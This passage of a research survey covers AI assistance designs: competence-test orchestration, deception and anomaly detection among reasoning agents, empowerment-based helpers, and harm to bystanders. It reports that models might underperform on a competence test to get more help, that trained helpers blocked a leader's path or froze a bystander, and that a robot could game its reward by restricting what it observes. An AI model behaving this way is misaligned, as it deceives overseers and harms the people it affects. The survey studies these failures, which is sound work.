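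*Competence-Aware Orchestration for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's test results to decide how much help the model needs. The system can have one language model answer a question in several roles that exchange messages. Each model first takes a fixed test of 48 questions, 12 in each of four areas, ordered from easy to hard. The system uses the results to estimate how competent the model is on a new question. Training pushes the average activation of the roles towards the model's failure rate when it works alone, so if a model gets a question right 80 percent of the time, the target is 20 percent.

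They compared this with G-Designer, an earlier method that fits the team to the question but not to the model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, average accuracy rose from 87.2 to 90.0 percent for three stronger models, with 36 percent less text processed per question. For three weaker models, it rose from 74.1 to 78.7 percent. Replacing the test results with written descriptions of the model doubled the amount of text and lowered accuracy by about three points. For the stronger models, the reduction in text made up for the text used in the test after about 28 questions. However, the MMLU sample had only 153 questions, so the gains on the two models not used in training amount to about one and three more correct answers. The profile is also reliable only if a model does its best on the test, which it may not do if appearing weak brings it more help.

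### Whose costs count

An agent could score perfectly on Chu and Huang's benchmark without caring about its partner at all. The agent minimizes the total of the fees and losses given in its instructions, so it helps the partner only when helping lowers that total. In the giving game, such an agent would pay 1 to give the partner 3 only if it expected more than 1 back. Chu and Huang draw on research showing that close control can reduce people's effort, but a partner's annoyance at being checked affects the score only if it changes the quality of the partner's work.

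The formula can also describe an agent that cares about its partner if a designer adds the partner's losses to cₜ. The same backward calculation would then find that agent's best choices. The agent would still need accurate estimates, because if it overestimates what its help will achieve, it can waste that help on the wrong problem.

### Partners who reason more deeply

A partner that anticipates how the agent will interpret its behaviour can act in ways that mislead the agent. *AVCORP* (2026), which deals with deception among language-model agents, distinguishes between asking what a partner believes and asking what the partner wants the agent to believe, and why. It argues that detecting deception requires the second question.

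Some agents cannot correctly model the agent they are deciding whether to rely on. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal as *ℵ-IPOMDP*, 2026) studies agents that reason to different depths. The shallowest agents do not model others at all, and each deeper agent models others as reasoning one level less deeply than itself. An agent cannot correctly model one that reasons more deeply than it does, because the deeper agent's plan includes a model of the shallower agent, which would then have to contain a model of itself.

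Alon and colleagues show the consequences in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives 1 unit and offers the receiver a share. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. The receiver believes that the sender either makes random offers or seeks profit and will raise a low offer after a refusal. It therefore refuses low offers from a profit-seeking sender until they improve. It accepts every offer from a random sender, because refusing would not improve later offers.

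A sender that reasons more deeply can simulate this reasoning. It opens with a fairly generous offer, which a simple profit-seeker would be very unlikely to make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, but the receiver still believes it is random, because a random sender is equally likely to make any sequence of offers. In the simulations, the sender kept 40 to 70 percent more than the receiver expected, depending on the sender's preferences. As with a feigned bad back, the victim puts up with the behaviour because it believes that refusing won't change it.

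Reasoning one level deeper than the deceiver protects an agent from deception only until another agent reasons deeper still. In a second game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player saw through a bluff and exploited the bluffer, who attributed its opponent's surprising moves to chance.

### An alarm and a fallback

The defence that Alon and colleagues propose requires the victim only to notice that its partner fits none of the types it knows, not to understand the deception. For each type, the victim runs two checks after every round. The first tests whether the partner's moves look typical of that type. In the ultimatum game, the receiver simulates many sequences of offers, compresses them with the file-compression program gzip, and checks whether the real sequence compresses about as well. A sender that repeats the same low offer too often produces a sequence that compresses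 too well to be random. The second compares the receiver's total earnings with what it would expect to earn from that type. A type that fails either check is ruled out permanently.

When no types are left, the victim stops using its model of the partner and switches to a fallback policy. In the ultimatum game, it refuses every later offer. In the zero-sum game, it plays the move whose worst outcome is least bad. The deeper agent can foresee this switch and so has a reason not to trigger it too early. With one choice of settings, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40 percent.

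With the defence in place, the sender still deceived the receiver but profited less from it. It posed as random, varying its offers enough to pass the first check and paying enough to pass the second. Some settings left the receiver much worse off than with no defence, because a sender that could no longer profit let the alarm go off and the game ended. In certain cases, the receiver lost more than half its earnings. No single setting worked best against every sender. Strict settings also raised false alarms against senders that really were random. Such senders don't respond to refusals, so the receiver gave up its income without deterring anyone. As designed, the alarm can also go off when a partner is unexpectedly generous.

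Unreliable partners create the same difficulty in the giving game. Suppose an honest partner gives in all ten rounds, but each gift has a 20 percent chance of getting lost. An agent that stops giving if five or fewer gifts arrive will wrongly reject about 3 percent of such partners. An exploiter whose gifts always arrive can avoid rejection by sending six. The agent then receives benefits of 18 instead of the 24 it would expect from an honest partner. If the agent requires eight gifts, the exploiter has to send eight, but the agent rejects about 32 percent of honest partners.

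Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the all-or-nothing alarm with a degree of confidence, which would soften the response to innocent mistakes. A softer response may also deter less, which matters particularly for an agent that cares about its partner. A selfish receiver that refuses an offer of 0.1 loses 0.1. A receiver that values the sender's payoff at half its own loses 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55, because its refusal also destroys the sender's 0.9. A sender who knows this has good reason to doubt that the receiver will refuse, unless the switch to the fallback is automatic. But with an automatic switch, a caring receiver also loses more than a selfish one every time the alarm is false.

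## Rewarding an agent for another agent's ability to act

A designer can make an agent care about its partner by penalizing the agent for the partner's losses, but the designer then has to know what the partner counts as a loss. Some researchers try to avoid needing that knowledge by rewarding the agent for increasing what its partner can do and letting the partner choose what to do. A robot trained this way would clear a blocked doorway without knowing why its partner might want to go through.

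The designer then needs a number that rises when the partner can do more. Researchers have proposed several, but some also rise when the partner is merely undecided, and some give the same value whether the partner is unable or unwilling to move a box.

### Empowerment

The oldest of these numbers is empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues borrowed the idea of channel capacity from communication engineering, where it means the most information a channel can carry. Here the channel runs from an agent's actions to the later state of the world. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, give the formula as

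C(s) = max I(aⁿ ; sₜ₊ₙ | s), taken over all ways of choosing aⁿ

where s is the current state, aⁿ is a sequence of n actions and sₜ₊ₙ is the state n steps later. I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much the later state reveals about the actions that led to it. Because of the maximum, the formula measures what the agent could bring about, whatever it usually does.

When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. Suppose the partner can reach 4 cells of the flat, and opening a door gives access to 4 more. Opening the door then raises the partner's empowerment from log₂ 4 = 2 bits to log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

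When actions can fail, the measure also depends on how reliable they are. Suppose an agent can push a switch left or right, and the switch goes the other way 10 percent of the time. This switch carries 0.53 bits instead of the 1 bit a perfect switch would carry, because its final position is weaker evidence of what the agent did.

Some failures don't lower empowerment, though, because it measures control over which state follows, and a breakage counts as a state like any other. Suppose the partner who drops one box in five can either carry a box or leave it. If a dropped box stays where it was, undamaged, this choice carries about 0.62 bits. If the box holds china and smashes when dropped, the choice carries a full bit, the same as for a partner who never drops anything, because a smashed box shows as clearly as a carried one that the partner tried to move it.

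The helper also needs to know what its partner can do. A ladder adds nothing to the empowerment of someone who cannot climb, but a robot that assumes everyone can climb will fetch one anyway. Suppose the heavy box blocks the doorway. If the partner can lift it, the 4 cells beyond are already within reach, and the robot adds nothing by moving the box. If the partner can't, moving it adds one bit. After seeing its partner leave the box in place for three evenings, a robot that considers both inability and unwillingness estimates a chance of about 49 percent that the partner can't lift it, so it expects to add 0.49 bits. A partner can raise that estimate, and so get more help, by pretending to have a bad back.

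### Three measures of choice

Ellis and colleagues point out that empowerment is hard to use in practice. It requires a search over sequences of actions, and mutual information is difficult to compute in large environments or over long periods. Franzmeyer and colleagues, who trained a helper to hold a door open for another agent, avoid the search by using three simpler measures. They call the agent that receives the help the leader, and they define its choice in a state s as one of the following:

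- Discrete choice is the number of states the leader can be in after n steps.
- Entropic choice is H(sₜ₊ₙ | s), the entropy of the leader's state after n steps.
- Immediate choice is H(aₜ | s), the entropy of the leader's next action.

Entropy is the average uncertainty about an outcome, in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for an outcome that is certain. Immediate choice takes the least computation of the three, since it requires only the probabilities of the leader's next action. It equals entropic choice one step ahead if each action leads with certainty to a different state.

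The argument for all of these measures is that most goals are easier to reach from a state with more options. Suppose the flat has 16 cells and the leader's goal is equally likely to be any one of them. With the door shut, the leader can reach 4 cells, so the chance that the goal is among them is 25 percent. If the helper opens the door, the leader can reach 8 cells, which doubles the chance to 50 percent without the helper having to guess the goal.

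That calculation depends on goals being spread evenly. If the door opens onto an empty cupboard, the leader still gains one bit but doesn't benefit. Because the measure is logarithmic, going from 64 cells to 128 adds one bit, just as going from 4 to 8 does, although it adds sixteen times as many cells. A helper that maximizes bits will therefore favour a leader with few options more than a helper that maximizes the number of cells would. This preference may well be an advantage when choosing whom to help, but the argument from goals doesn't justify it.

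### Decided and undecided leaders

Entropic and immediate choice depend on the leader's actual behaviour, so unlike a simple count of options, they can be low even when the leader is free to choose. A leader who goes left or right with equal probability has an immediate choice of 1 bit, while one who goes left 99 percent of the time has 0.08 bits. Both can go either way, but the second has a strong preference for left. A helper that maximizes immediate choice therefore gets more reward by keeping its leader undecided.

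The problem can even reverse the value of opening a door. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the leader wanders evenly among its 4 cells while the door is shut, because the apple is out of reach. Once the door is open, it ends up at the apple 93 percent of the time and in each of the other 7 cells 1 percent of the time.

| | Door shut | Door open |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete choice | 4 states | 8 states |
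| Empowerment | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| Entropic choice | 2 bits | 0.56 bits |

Opening the door gives the leader what it wants but lowers its entropic choice by more than two thirds, so a helper rewarded only for entropic choice would keep the door shut.

However, uncertainty about behaviour doesn't always mean indecision. If half of all leaders always go left and the other half always go right, a helper that cannot tell them apart sees the same 50/50 split as it would if each leader were undecided. High entropy then reflects a variety of goals, which is what the argument for more options assumes. But as the helper learns to recognize individuals, the entropy it measures falls towards zero, although no leader has lost an option. The helper's reward therefore depends partly on how little it knows about its leader, which is odd for an agent that is supposed to model its partner well.

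### What Franzmeyer's helpers did

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their helpers in small rooms on a grid, in a foraging game, and in a game of tag where the helper can protect the leader from pursuers. In the room with the switch, the helper learned to hold the door open. In all three kinds of environment, helpers trained to increase the leader's choices helped the leader about as much as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and in some cases more.

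In foraging and tag, the helper's reward came directly from the leader's policy, the exact probabilities with which the leader would choose each action. A household robot has no such access to its human partner. These two games therefore test whether increasing the leader's immediate choice helps the leader, but they provide little evidence about whether a helper could measure that choice by watching.

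In another room, which had a dead end, the researchers found that the method can fail by leading the helper to block the leader's path. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader's apple lies at the end of a 3-cell corridor off a 12-cell room. The leader can reach 3 cells within two steps from the end of the corridor, but about 10 from the middle of the room. A helper that looks two steps ahead therefore gets more reward when the leader stays in the room. It can ensure this by standing in the corridor, which harms the leader by keeping it from the apple.

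Looking further ahead would remove this error. Within twenty steps, the leader can reach all 15 cells from anywhere if the corridor is open, but only 12 if the helper blocks it. This works because the leader can walk back out, so it would not work for a goal that permanently closes off other options.

In the main experiments, the leader had finished learning and its policy did not change, so it could not learn to exploit the fact that the helper would help whatever the leader did. In an appendix, Franzmeyer and colleagues trained both agents together in the grid rooms and got the same outcomes. This makes it less likely that the results depended on a leader that never adapts. It is still a weak test of exploitation, because the helper had no work or possessions of its own for a leader to disrupt or take.

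### The giving game in bits

To see what a leader could take, suppose that A in the giving game values B's options, and that B can keep or spend each unit it receives. With m units, B can end up with anything from 0 to m, which makes m + 1 possible states. Giving 3 units to a B that has nothing therefore raises its options from 1 state to 4, an increase of 2 bits.

If A's reward consists only of B's bits, A gives in every round and loses 10 over ten rounds, like any agent that always gives.

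Suppose A also counts its own losses, weighing one unit lost against one bit gained by B. The first gift is still worthwhile, since A loses 1 unit and B gains 2 bits. A second gift would take B from 4 states to 7, which adds only 0.81 bits, so A stops. The logarithm therefore limits A's losses without any rule about reciprocity. Against a partner that saves what it gets, A loses 1 unit in total, the same as tit-for-tat loses to a partner that never gives.

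B can undo this by spending each gift at once. It then starts every round with nothing, so the next gift again adds 2 bits, and A gives all ten times. Hiding the gifts would also work. Anyone who can keep the measured need high can exploit an agent that helps in proportion to it. The same agent stops giving to a partner who saves, even one who would have returned the favours.

### From random simulations to effective empowerment

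The first attempts to use empowerment for assistance relied on simulation. Du and colleagues introduced Assistance via Empowerment (AvE) in 2020. The method simulates the human taking random actions and uses the variance of the final states as a proxy for empowerment.

Variance is a rough substitute for measuring how many destinations a person can reach. A person who ends up in cell 1 or cell 9 of a corridor, with equal probability, has two possible destinations (1 bit) and a variance of 16. A person who is equally likely to end up in any of cells 3 to 7 has five possible destinations (2.3 bits) but a variance of only 2. Random simulations are also of little use for skilled tasks, since random movements in a kitchen very rarely produce a soup.

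In 2024, Myers, Ellis and colleagues, in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, proposed a measure that uses the human's actual behaviour instead. They call it effective empowerment:

E(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · I(aₜ ; s⁺ | sₜ) ]

Here π_H and π_R are the policies of the human and the robot, aₜ is the human's action at step t, and s⁺ is a state some random number of steps later. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead the measure extends and how much weight later steps get. The robot's reward is high if the human's actions influence the future now and will continue to do so at later steps. The measure takes no maximum over possible actions, because the robot observes only the actions the human takes.

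Myers and colleagues regard this as a strength as well as a simplification, since it directs help towards states the human may want to reach. As a result, however, effective empowerment does not distinguish between a partner who is unable to do something and one who chooses not to. A partner who could lift the box but never does reaches the same 4 cells as one with a bad back. Moving the box away increases the effective empowerment of either partner, provided that both would sometimes use the doorway. Under the original definition, the robot gains nothing by moving the box if it knows that the partner can lift it.

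### Estimating it without a model of the world

The robot still has to estimate the mutual information. Myers and colleagues do this by training a network to recognize which future states belong with which situations:

1. The robot records play with its partner and stores it as states, actions and the states that came later.
2. One part of the network turns the current state and both agents' actions into a list of numbers. Another part does the same without the human's action, and a third part does it for a future state.
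3. Training adjusts the lists so that a situation matches the future that really followed it and doesn't match futures taken from other moments. This is called contrastive learning.
4. The robot compares how well the future matches when it knows the human's action and when it doesn't. The difference estimates log [P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s)], apart from a constant that does not affect which behaviour is best.
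5. The robot uses this difference as its reward, adjusts its policy by reinforcement learning, and collects more play.

Suppose the chance of a full pot of soup following is 25 percent given the current state of the kitchen, and 50 percent once the human picks up an onion. If the soup does follow, the robot's reward for that step is log₂ (0.50 / 0.25) = 1 bit. Averaged over all steps, these rewards give the mutual information in the formula.

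The robot therefore gets more reward for help that depends on what its human partner does. If it washes up every evening, the plates end up clean whatever the partner does, so the partner's actions carry no information about the outcome. If it washes up only when the partner leaves the plates by the sink, that action determines the outcome and carries up to one bit of information about it. Washing up unprompted can still increase the reward indirectly, for example if clean plates let the partner cook more dishes.

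Myers and colleagues observed something like this in the cooking game Overcooked. Their robot followed the simulated human's lead. It waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one to that pot, even though finishing another pot that was nearly full might have been quicker.

### How well the estimator worked

On a grid where the robot moves blocks out of a simulated human's way, the new method and AvE did about equally well with two blocks, though AvE learned faster. With five, seven or ten blocks, the new method earned much more reward, and AvE did worse than a robot that moved at random.

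The table gives the results in Overcooked, where the simulated human imitates recorded play. Myers and colleagues also included a method that infers the human's reward function and then tries to increase that reward.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
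| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment, the new method, had the best average score in all three kitchens. The random robot is the more informative baseline, because it beat both rival methods or came very close to them in every kitchen. Effective empowerment improved on the random robot's score by 21, 40 and 32 percent. Those are real gains, but they are hardly evidence that helping without knowing the goal works better than guessing the goal well, since the reward inference here was no better than random.

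No real people took part. The method requires the robot to see the human's actions, which is difficult outside a game, and the robot learns by trial and error with the human present. Myers and colleagues also warn that if a robot can restrict what it observes, it may find ways to earn the reward without helping.

### When more empowerment means more reward

Myers and colleagues also prove a connection between the human's influence and the human's success, and describe it as the first formal result of its kind. For a long enough horizon,

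√E ≤ (β / e) · J

where E is effective empowerment, J is the reward the human earns on average across possible goals, β describes how strongly the human favours better actions over worse ones, and e is about 2.72. Turned round, the inequality says that J is at least (e / β) · √E. If effective empowerment is high, average reward cannot be very low.

This sets a lower bound on the average reward. The bound grows slowly, since doubling it requires four times the empowerment. A robot can raise the bound without increasing the reward, and some ways of increasing the reward lower the bound.

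The proof also assumes that the human's possible reward functions are spread evenly over the states of the world, and that some pair of policies can reach every state. The first assumption matters most here. It generalizes the even spread of goals in the 16-cell flat, and it fails for actual people, who care a great deal about a few outcomes and not at all about most. The theorem gives no guarantee for a particular person with a particular goal.

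Myers and colleagues themselves give the example of a family with a child, which can travel to fewer places on holiday, though nobody wants an assistant that prevents families from having children. The dead end in Franzmeyer's room also limits a person's choices, but the person can walk back out. Having a child can't be undone, so looking further ahead would not correct the assistant's mistake.

They also note that a designer could reverse the sign of the reward and train an agent to reduce someone's options, such as a political opponent's. Even with the right sign, the designer has to choose whose options count, and helping one person can take options from another.

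### Training a coding assistant

Ellis and colleagues applied the same idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts well but then solves a different problem from the one the programmer has in mind. The programmer accepts it and then spends time fixing it. Ellis and colleagues want the assistant to write the obvious part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

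Their method, called Empower, needs only a collection of finished programs:

1. Take a program and cut it at a random point.
2. Ask a language model how probable the text after the cut is, first for one token (a word or piece of a word), then for two, and so on.
3. Keep the longest stretch whose total probability stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to produce that stretch and then stop.

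For example, if the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.60, their product is 0.90 after three tokens and 0.54 after four. With a threshold of 0.80, the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

Empowerment is based on the mutual information between an action and the future, which cannot exceed the action's entropy. Text that is easy to predict therefore gives the programmer little influence, and the assistant might as well write it. The method relies on this implication, but high entropy does not guarantee high influence. For example, a variable's name is hard to predict and recurs throughout the program. Knowing it makes the later text much easier to predict, but the choice of name has no effect on what the program does.

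By design, the language model that judges the probabilities receives only the code so far, not the problem the programmer is trying to solve. A model given the problem could predict far more of the solution, so the assistant would learn to write more of it and leave fewer decisions to the programmer. Withholding the problem protects the programmer's share of the work, but only where the conventional code is also the unimportant code. A programmer with an unusual aim may need to think hardest where most people would write the standard line.

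### What programmers got from it

Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower on 554 LiveCodeBench problems, with a language model, Gemma-3-27B, playing the human programmer. In each round, the assistant suggested code, and the simulated programmer accepted or rejected it and then added up to 10 tokens of its own. The programmer solved more problems with Empower than with untrained assistants or assistants trained to write a fixed or random number of tokens. With Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, the share of problems solved was more than double that of the strongest alternative.

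They also scored each correct solution by how much text the simulated programmer had to read and write, counting a written token as five times as costly as a read one. A correct program that took 1,000 tokens of reading and 400 of writing scores 0.74, and a wrong program scores 0. Empower came first on this measure too. (Short suggestions alone did not achieve this. An untrained assistant limited to 10 tokens had its suggestions accepted nearly as often with two of the three models, but solved fewer problems.)

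Gemma also wrote the programs used for training, with one attempt at each of 4,138 problems, and incorrect programs were included. The assistant had therefore learned what was predictable in the code of the same model it later helped. The trained alternatives had this advantage too, and Empower still led in the number of solved problems and the combined score when a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, played the programmer. But a person's code may be less predictable, or predictable in other places.

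The researchers then ran a study with 18 people. Each worked on a Python problem alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One was Empower and the other was the untrained model, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Empower | Untrained, up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
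| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the 18 participants preferred Empower for practical use. The reported p-value of 0.015 corresponds to a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.03. Eleven participants found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be due to chance.

The lower number of deletions for Empower is less impressive than it looks, because its suggestions were about half as long as the other assistant's and participants accepted fewer of them, about 17 against 21. If accepted suggestions were of average length, participants deleted about 22 percent of the text they accepted from Empower and 16 percent of the text they accepted from the other assistant. They seem to have liked that Empower interrupted them less.

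It is harder to say how much of this comes from empowerment, because the study did not include an assistant trained on the same programs to make short suggestions. The study also used a much lower threshold than the simulation. By the paper's formula, the simulated assistant kept writing only while the total probability of its text stayed above about 80 percent, whereas the one in the study could go down to about 6 percent. Text that the model gives a probability of 6 percent is no longer obvious, although the pilot participants preferred this setting. Preference, acceptance and deletions also do not show whether people could do more with the assistant than without it.

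### Do ordinary assistants support what people can do?

Developers train most assistants to be helpful in other ways, which may or may not leave users more capable. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests language models on six kinds of behaviour that support a user's agency, meaning the user's ability to make and carry out their own decisions. The models showed low to moderate support overall. Anthropic's models had the highest overall scores but the lowest scores on avoiding value manipulation, so a model with a high overall score can still be weak in the behaviour a particular user needs.

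One of the six behaviours is encouraging learning. In these tests, a simulated user, often a university student, asks for guidance on a subject such as overfitting in linear regression but doesn't want to be told the answer. A model scores well if it gives the background and support the user needs without giving the answer. *HumanAgencyBench* connects this with empowerment, because someone who has learned a subject can do more in future. The scores describe how the models behave, but because the users are simulated, they cannot show whether any real student learned more.

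A coding assistant like Empower could also hinder learning. Its training measures only how much the programmer's next action influences the later text, not how the programmer's abilities change. The assistant writes standard loops because a language model can predict them easily. This saves an experienced programmer a chore but deprives a beginner of practice. Similarly, if the robot in the flat always carries the box for a partner recovering from a bad back, it may take away the exercise that would let the partner lift the box again.

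## When helping one agent limits another

Suppose a flatmate now shares the flat with the robot and its partner. The robot moves the heavy box out of the partner's doorway and into the only free spot, which is in front of the flatmate's door. The partner gains options and the flatmate loses them, but if the robot is rewarded only for the partner's options, its reward does not reflect the flatmate's loss.

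Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, call the flatmate a bystander, meaning someone the assistant affects but does not serve. They measure what the bystander loses as

D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

where J is the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over an episode with later steps counting for less. If D is positive, the trained assistant disempowers the bystander. The user and the bystander follow the same rules of behaviour in both cases, so any difference comes from the assistant.

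Measures that only count reachable states can miss this kind of loss. If the robot opens and shuts the flatmate's door on its own schedule, the flatmate can still get in and out, but no longer decides when. The flatmate's actions then carry less information about what happens next, so J falls.

The result also depends on which assistant the researcher uses as the reference. Yang and colleagues use one that acts at random, which they call "no assistance". In one of their layouts, the bystander starts in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant leaves the box there because the user's goal never appears in that corner. A random assistant would sometimes move the box, so leaving it there counts as disempowerment. Compared with an assistant that never moves, the bystander would have lost nothing, so failing to free them would not count as harm.

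### When small trade-offs add up

Yang and colleagues prove a theorem about when D is positive. They call an action a trade-off if it raises the user's present and future empowerment and lowers the bystander's, compared with the reference assistant. Suppose the trained assistant makes ten more trade-offs than the reference would, and each lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.3 bits, for a total loss of at least 3 bits. If the assistant's other actions restore at most 2 bits, the bystander ends up at least 1 bit worse off.

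The theorem does little more than assume a limit on the offsetting gains and then subtract. But it does show the need to check how often an assistant chooses trade-offs, as well as whether its surroundings offer any. Bottlenecks are the simplest case. If an assistant can help its user by closing a passage the bystander needs, it has a trade-off available every time the bystander comes near.

### Four hundred small flats

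To find out how often this happens, the researchers built Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated 5-by-5 grid rooms with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk the shortest path to a goal, score a point on reaching it, and get a new goal somewhere else. The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of assistant capability, and trained assistants with two objectives on each layout. One objective is to maximize the user's empowerment without knowing the user's goal. The other is to help the user reach the goal. The researchers call the second objective "goal inference", although the assistant is shown the goal.

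The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Empowerment maximization | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, without a body of its own | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The definition counts any loss, however small, so an assistant whose side effects were as likely to help as to harm would score about 50 percent. The figures in the first two rows are therefore weak evidence that assistants systematically work against bystanders. The table also leaves out how large the losses were. The layouts are not typical shared spaces, because the generator puts the user in a spot with few exits, surrounds it with boxes, and keeps the other boxes off the bystander's route to its first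 goal. From the start, then, the user needs help and the bystander has something to lose.

The gap between the two objectives is stronger evidence, because both assistants in each row worked on the same layouts. The gap is small in the first two rows and could be due to chance, but it is large in the last two. The bystander's outcome therefore depends on what the designer rewards, at least once the assistant is powerful enough to choose between methods.

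### Freezing the bystander

Giving the assistant the power to freeze the bystander raised the rate under goal inference from 58 to 96 percent. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise that gets in the user's way, which freezing removes. In the layout they examined most closely, the assistant froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

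Under empowerment maximization, the rate went from 31 to 27 percent. The researchers explain that this assistant's reward is computed from simulated futures in which the bystander wanders at random. Those simulations already include the wandering, so the assistant gains little by stopping it. They did not test this explanation by changing the simulation, and a drop of four points between two sets of 100 layouts could easily be chance. The comparison with a random assistant may also have lowered the rate. If the random assistant chooses the freezing action as often as its other actions, it freezes the bystander too, which makes the trained assistant look better by comparison. Both the 96 percent and the 27 percent would then understate the harm to the bystander.

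More capable assistants did not always do more harm. The clearest case is the fall from 56 to 31 percent when an empowerment-maximizing assistant lost its body and could move any box. Yang and colleagues think an assistant with more ways to help is less likely to need one that hurts someone. An assistant without a body also takes up no space. In one layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another, an assistant narrowed a passage with boxes and then stood in the gap. Both were maximizing the user's empowerment and had no information about where the bystander was trying to go.

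The experiments use a slightly different measure from the one in the definition. Under the definition, a bystander that always takes the shortest path would have almost no effective empowerment to lose, because its behaviour is almost perfectly predictable and so carries hardly any information. Yang and colleagues instead simulate every agent moving at random for three steps, and measure how much the bystander's first move reveals about where it ends up. This captures the effect of blocking a nearby doorway, but not one that the bystander would reach on the fourth step.

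### Rewarding the assistant for both

The obvious fix is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 layouts, which they made separately from the 400 by varying the positions of keys and goals. An agent had to fetch a key before its goal counted. An assistant serving only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts, or 96 percent, compared with 27 to 56 percent in the main experiment.

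In the 106 affected layouts, the joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached its goals more often, and the user less often, so the joint objective shifted some of the benefit of having an assistant from the user to the bystander. In a layout the paper shows in detail, both still did much better than with a random assistant. The experiment doesn't show how much worse off users would be in the layouts where the bystander had lost nothing to begin with, which made up between 44 and 73 percent of the main set.

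Equal weights also do not protect each individual. Suppose the partner can reach 4 cells of the flat and the flatmate can reach 2. Moving the box would let the partner reach 16 cells but leave the flatmate with only 1, and so no choice of where to go. The total would rise from 3 bits (2 + 1) to 4 (4 + 0), so a robot that maximizes the sum moves the box.

### Counting the goals a person can attain

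Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed an objective that would leave the box where it is. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, revised it and derived most of its form from explicit axioms. The later version has three layers:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, added up over a person's possible goals g

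P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·I), added up over people

L = −log₂ E[ (Σ γᵗ · 2^(−η·Pₜ))^ρ ], where the inner sum runs over future times t

I is one person's power, P is everyone's power at one moment, and L is everyone's power over time. C(g) is the probability that the person attains goal g if they want it, reduced a little for each step of delay.

A goal here is any set of states of the world that a person might want, and the list of goals has to cover every possible state. The robot doesn't know or guess which goals people actually have, but it needs a model of how each person would behave given each goal, including their mistakes, their habits and what they expect of others. In principle, such a model can distinguish the partner with a bad back from the partner who dislikes lifting, which effective empowerment cannot do. The second partner would lift the box for a goal that required it, so that goal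 counts towards their power. The robot still has to find out which kind of partner it has.

Because the exponent ζ is greater than 1, reliable options count for more. With ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham favour, a person who can attain either of two goals for certain has log₂ 2 = 1 bit, while a person with four goals, each attainable half the time, has log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. The measure also gives a lower score to the partner who drops one box of china in five, whom the original definition of empowerment treats as fully reliable. Suppose the possible goals are to have the china moved intact, left alone, or smashed. A careful partner can attain all three and has log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. The clumsy one attains the first only 80 percent of the time and has log₂ (0.64 + 1 + 1) = 1.40 bits.

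### A preference for equality

The second layer weighs one person's options against another's. Because of the negative exponent, someone with few options contributes a large term to the sum, while someone with many contributes almost nothing. With ξ = 1, moving the box in the example changes P from 0.42 to −0.09, so the robot leaves the box where it is. According to the 2025 paper, if one person loses one of a large number of options at this setting, the robot can make up for it by giving two more options to someone equally powerful, or five more to someone with twice as many.

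Heitzig and Potham want the formula to protect a person's last choice in particular. They prove that no gain to k other people who start at 1 bit can make up for taking someone from 1 bit to 0, provided that k is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 1, this guarantee covers gains to one other person but not to two. If three people have 1 bit each, then under the formula the robot should take away the first person's last choice as soon as this gives the other two more than 2 bits each (more than four options).

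Protecting one person's last choice against a million others takes a ξ of about 20. A small gain in bits for someone who has one bit more than their neighbour counts half as much at ξ = 1, but only about a millionth as much at ξ = 20. The formula therefore offers something like a right only by making the robot work almost entirely for whoever is worst off.

In the giving game, B could also exploit this preference by spending each gift at once, which would leave another person with fewer gifts. A robot that considers only the current round gives each gift to whoever has less at the time, so a saver gets at most one and a spender gets all the rest. A robot that looks further ahead can avoid this only if it predicts the spending.

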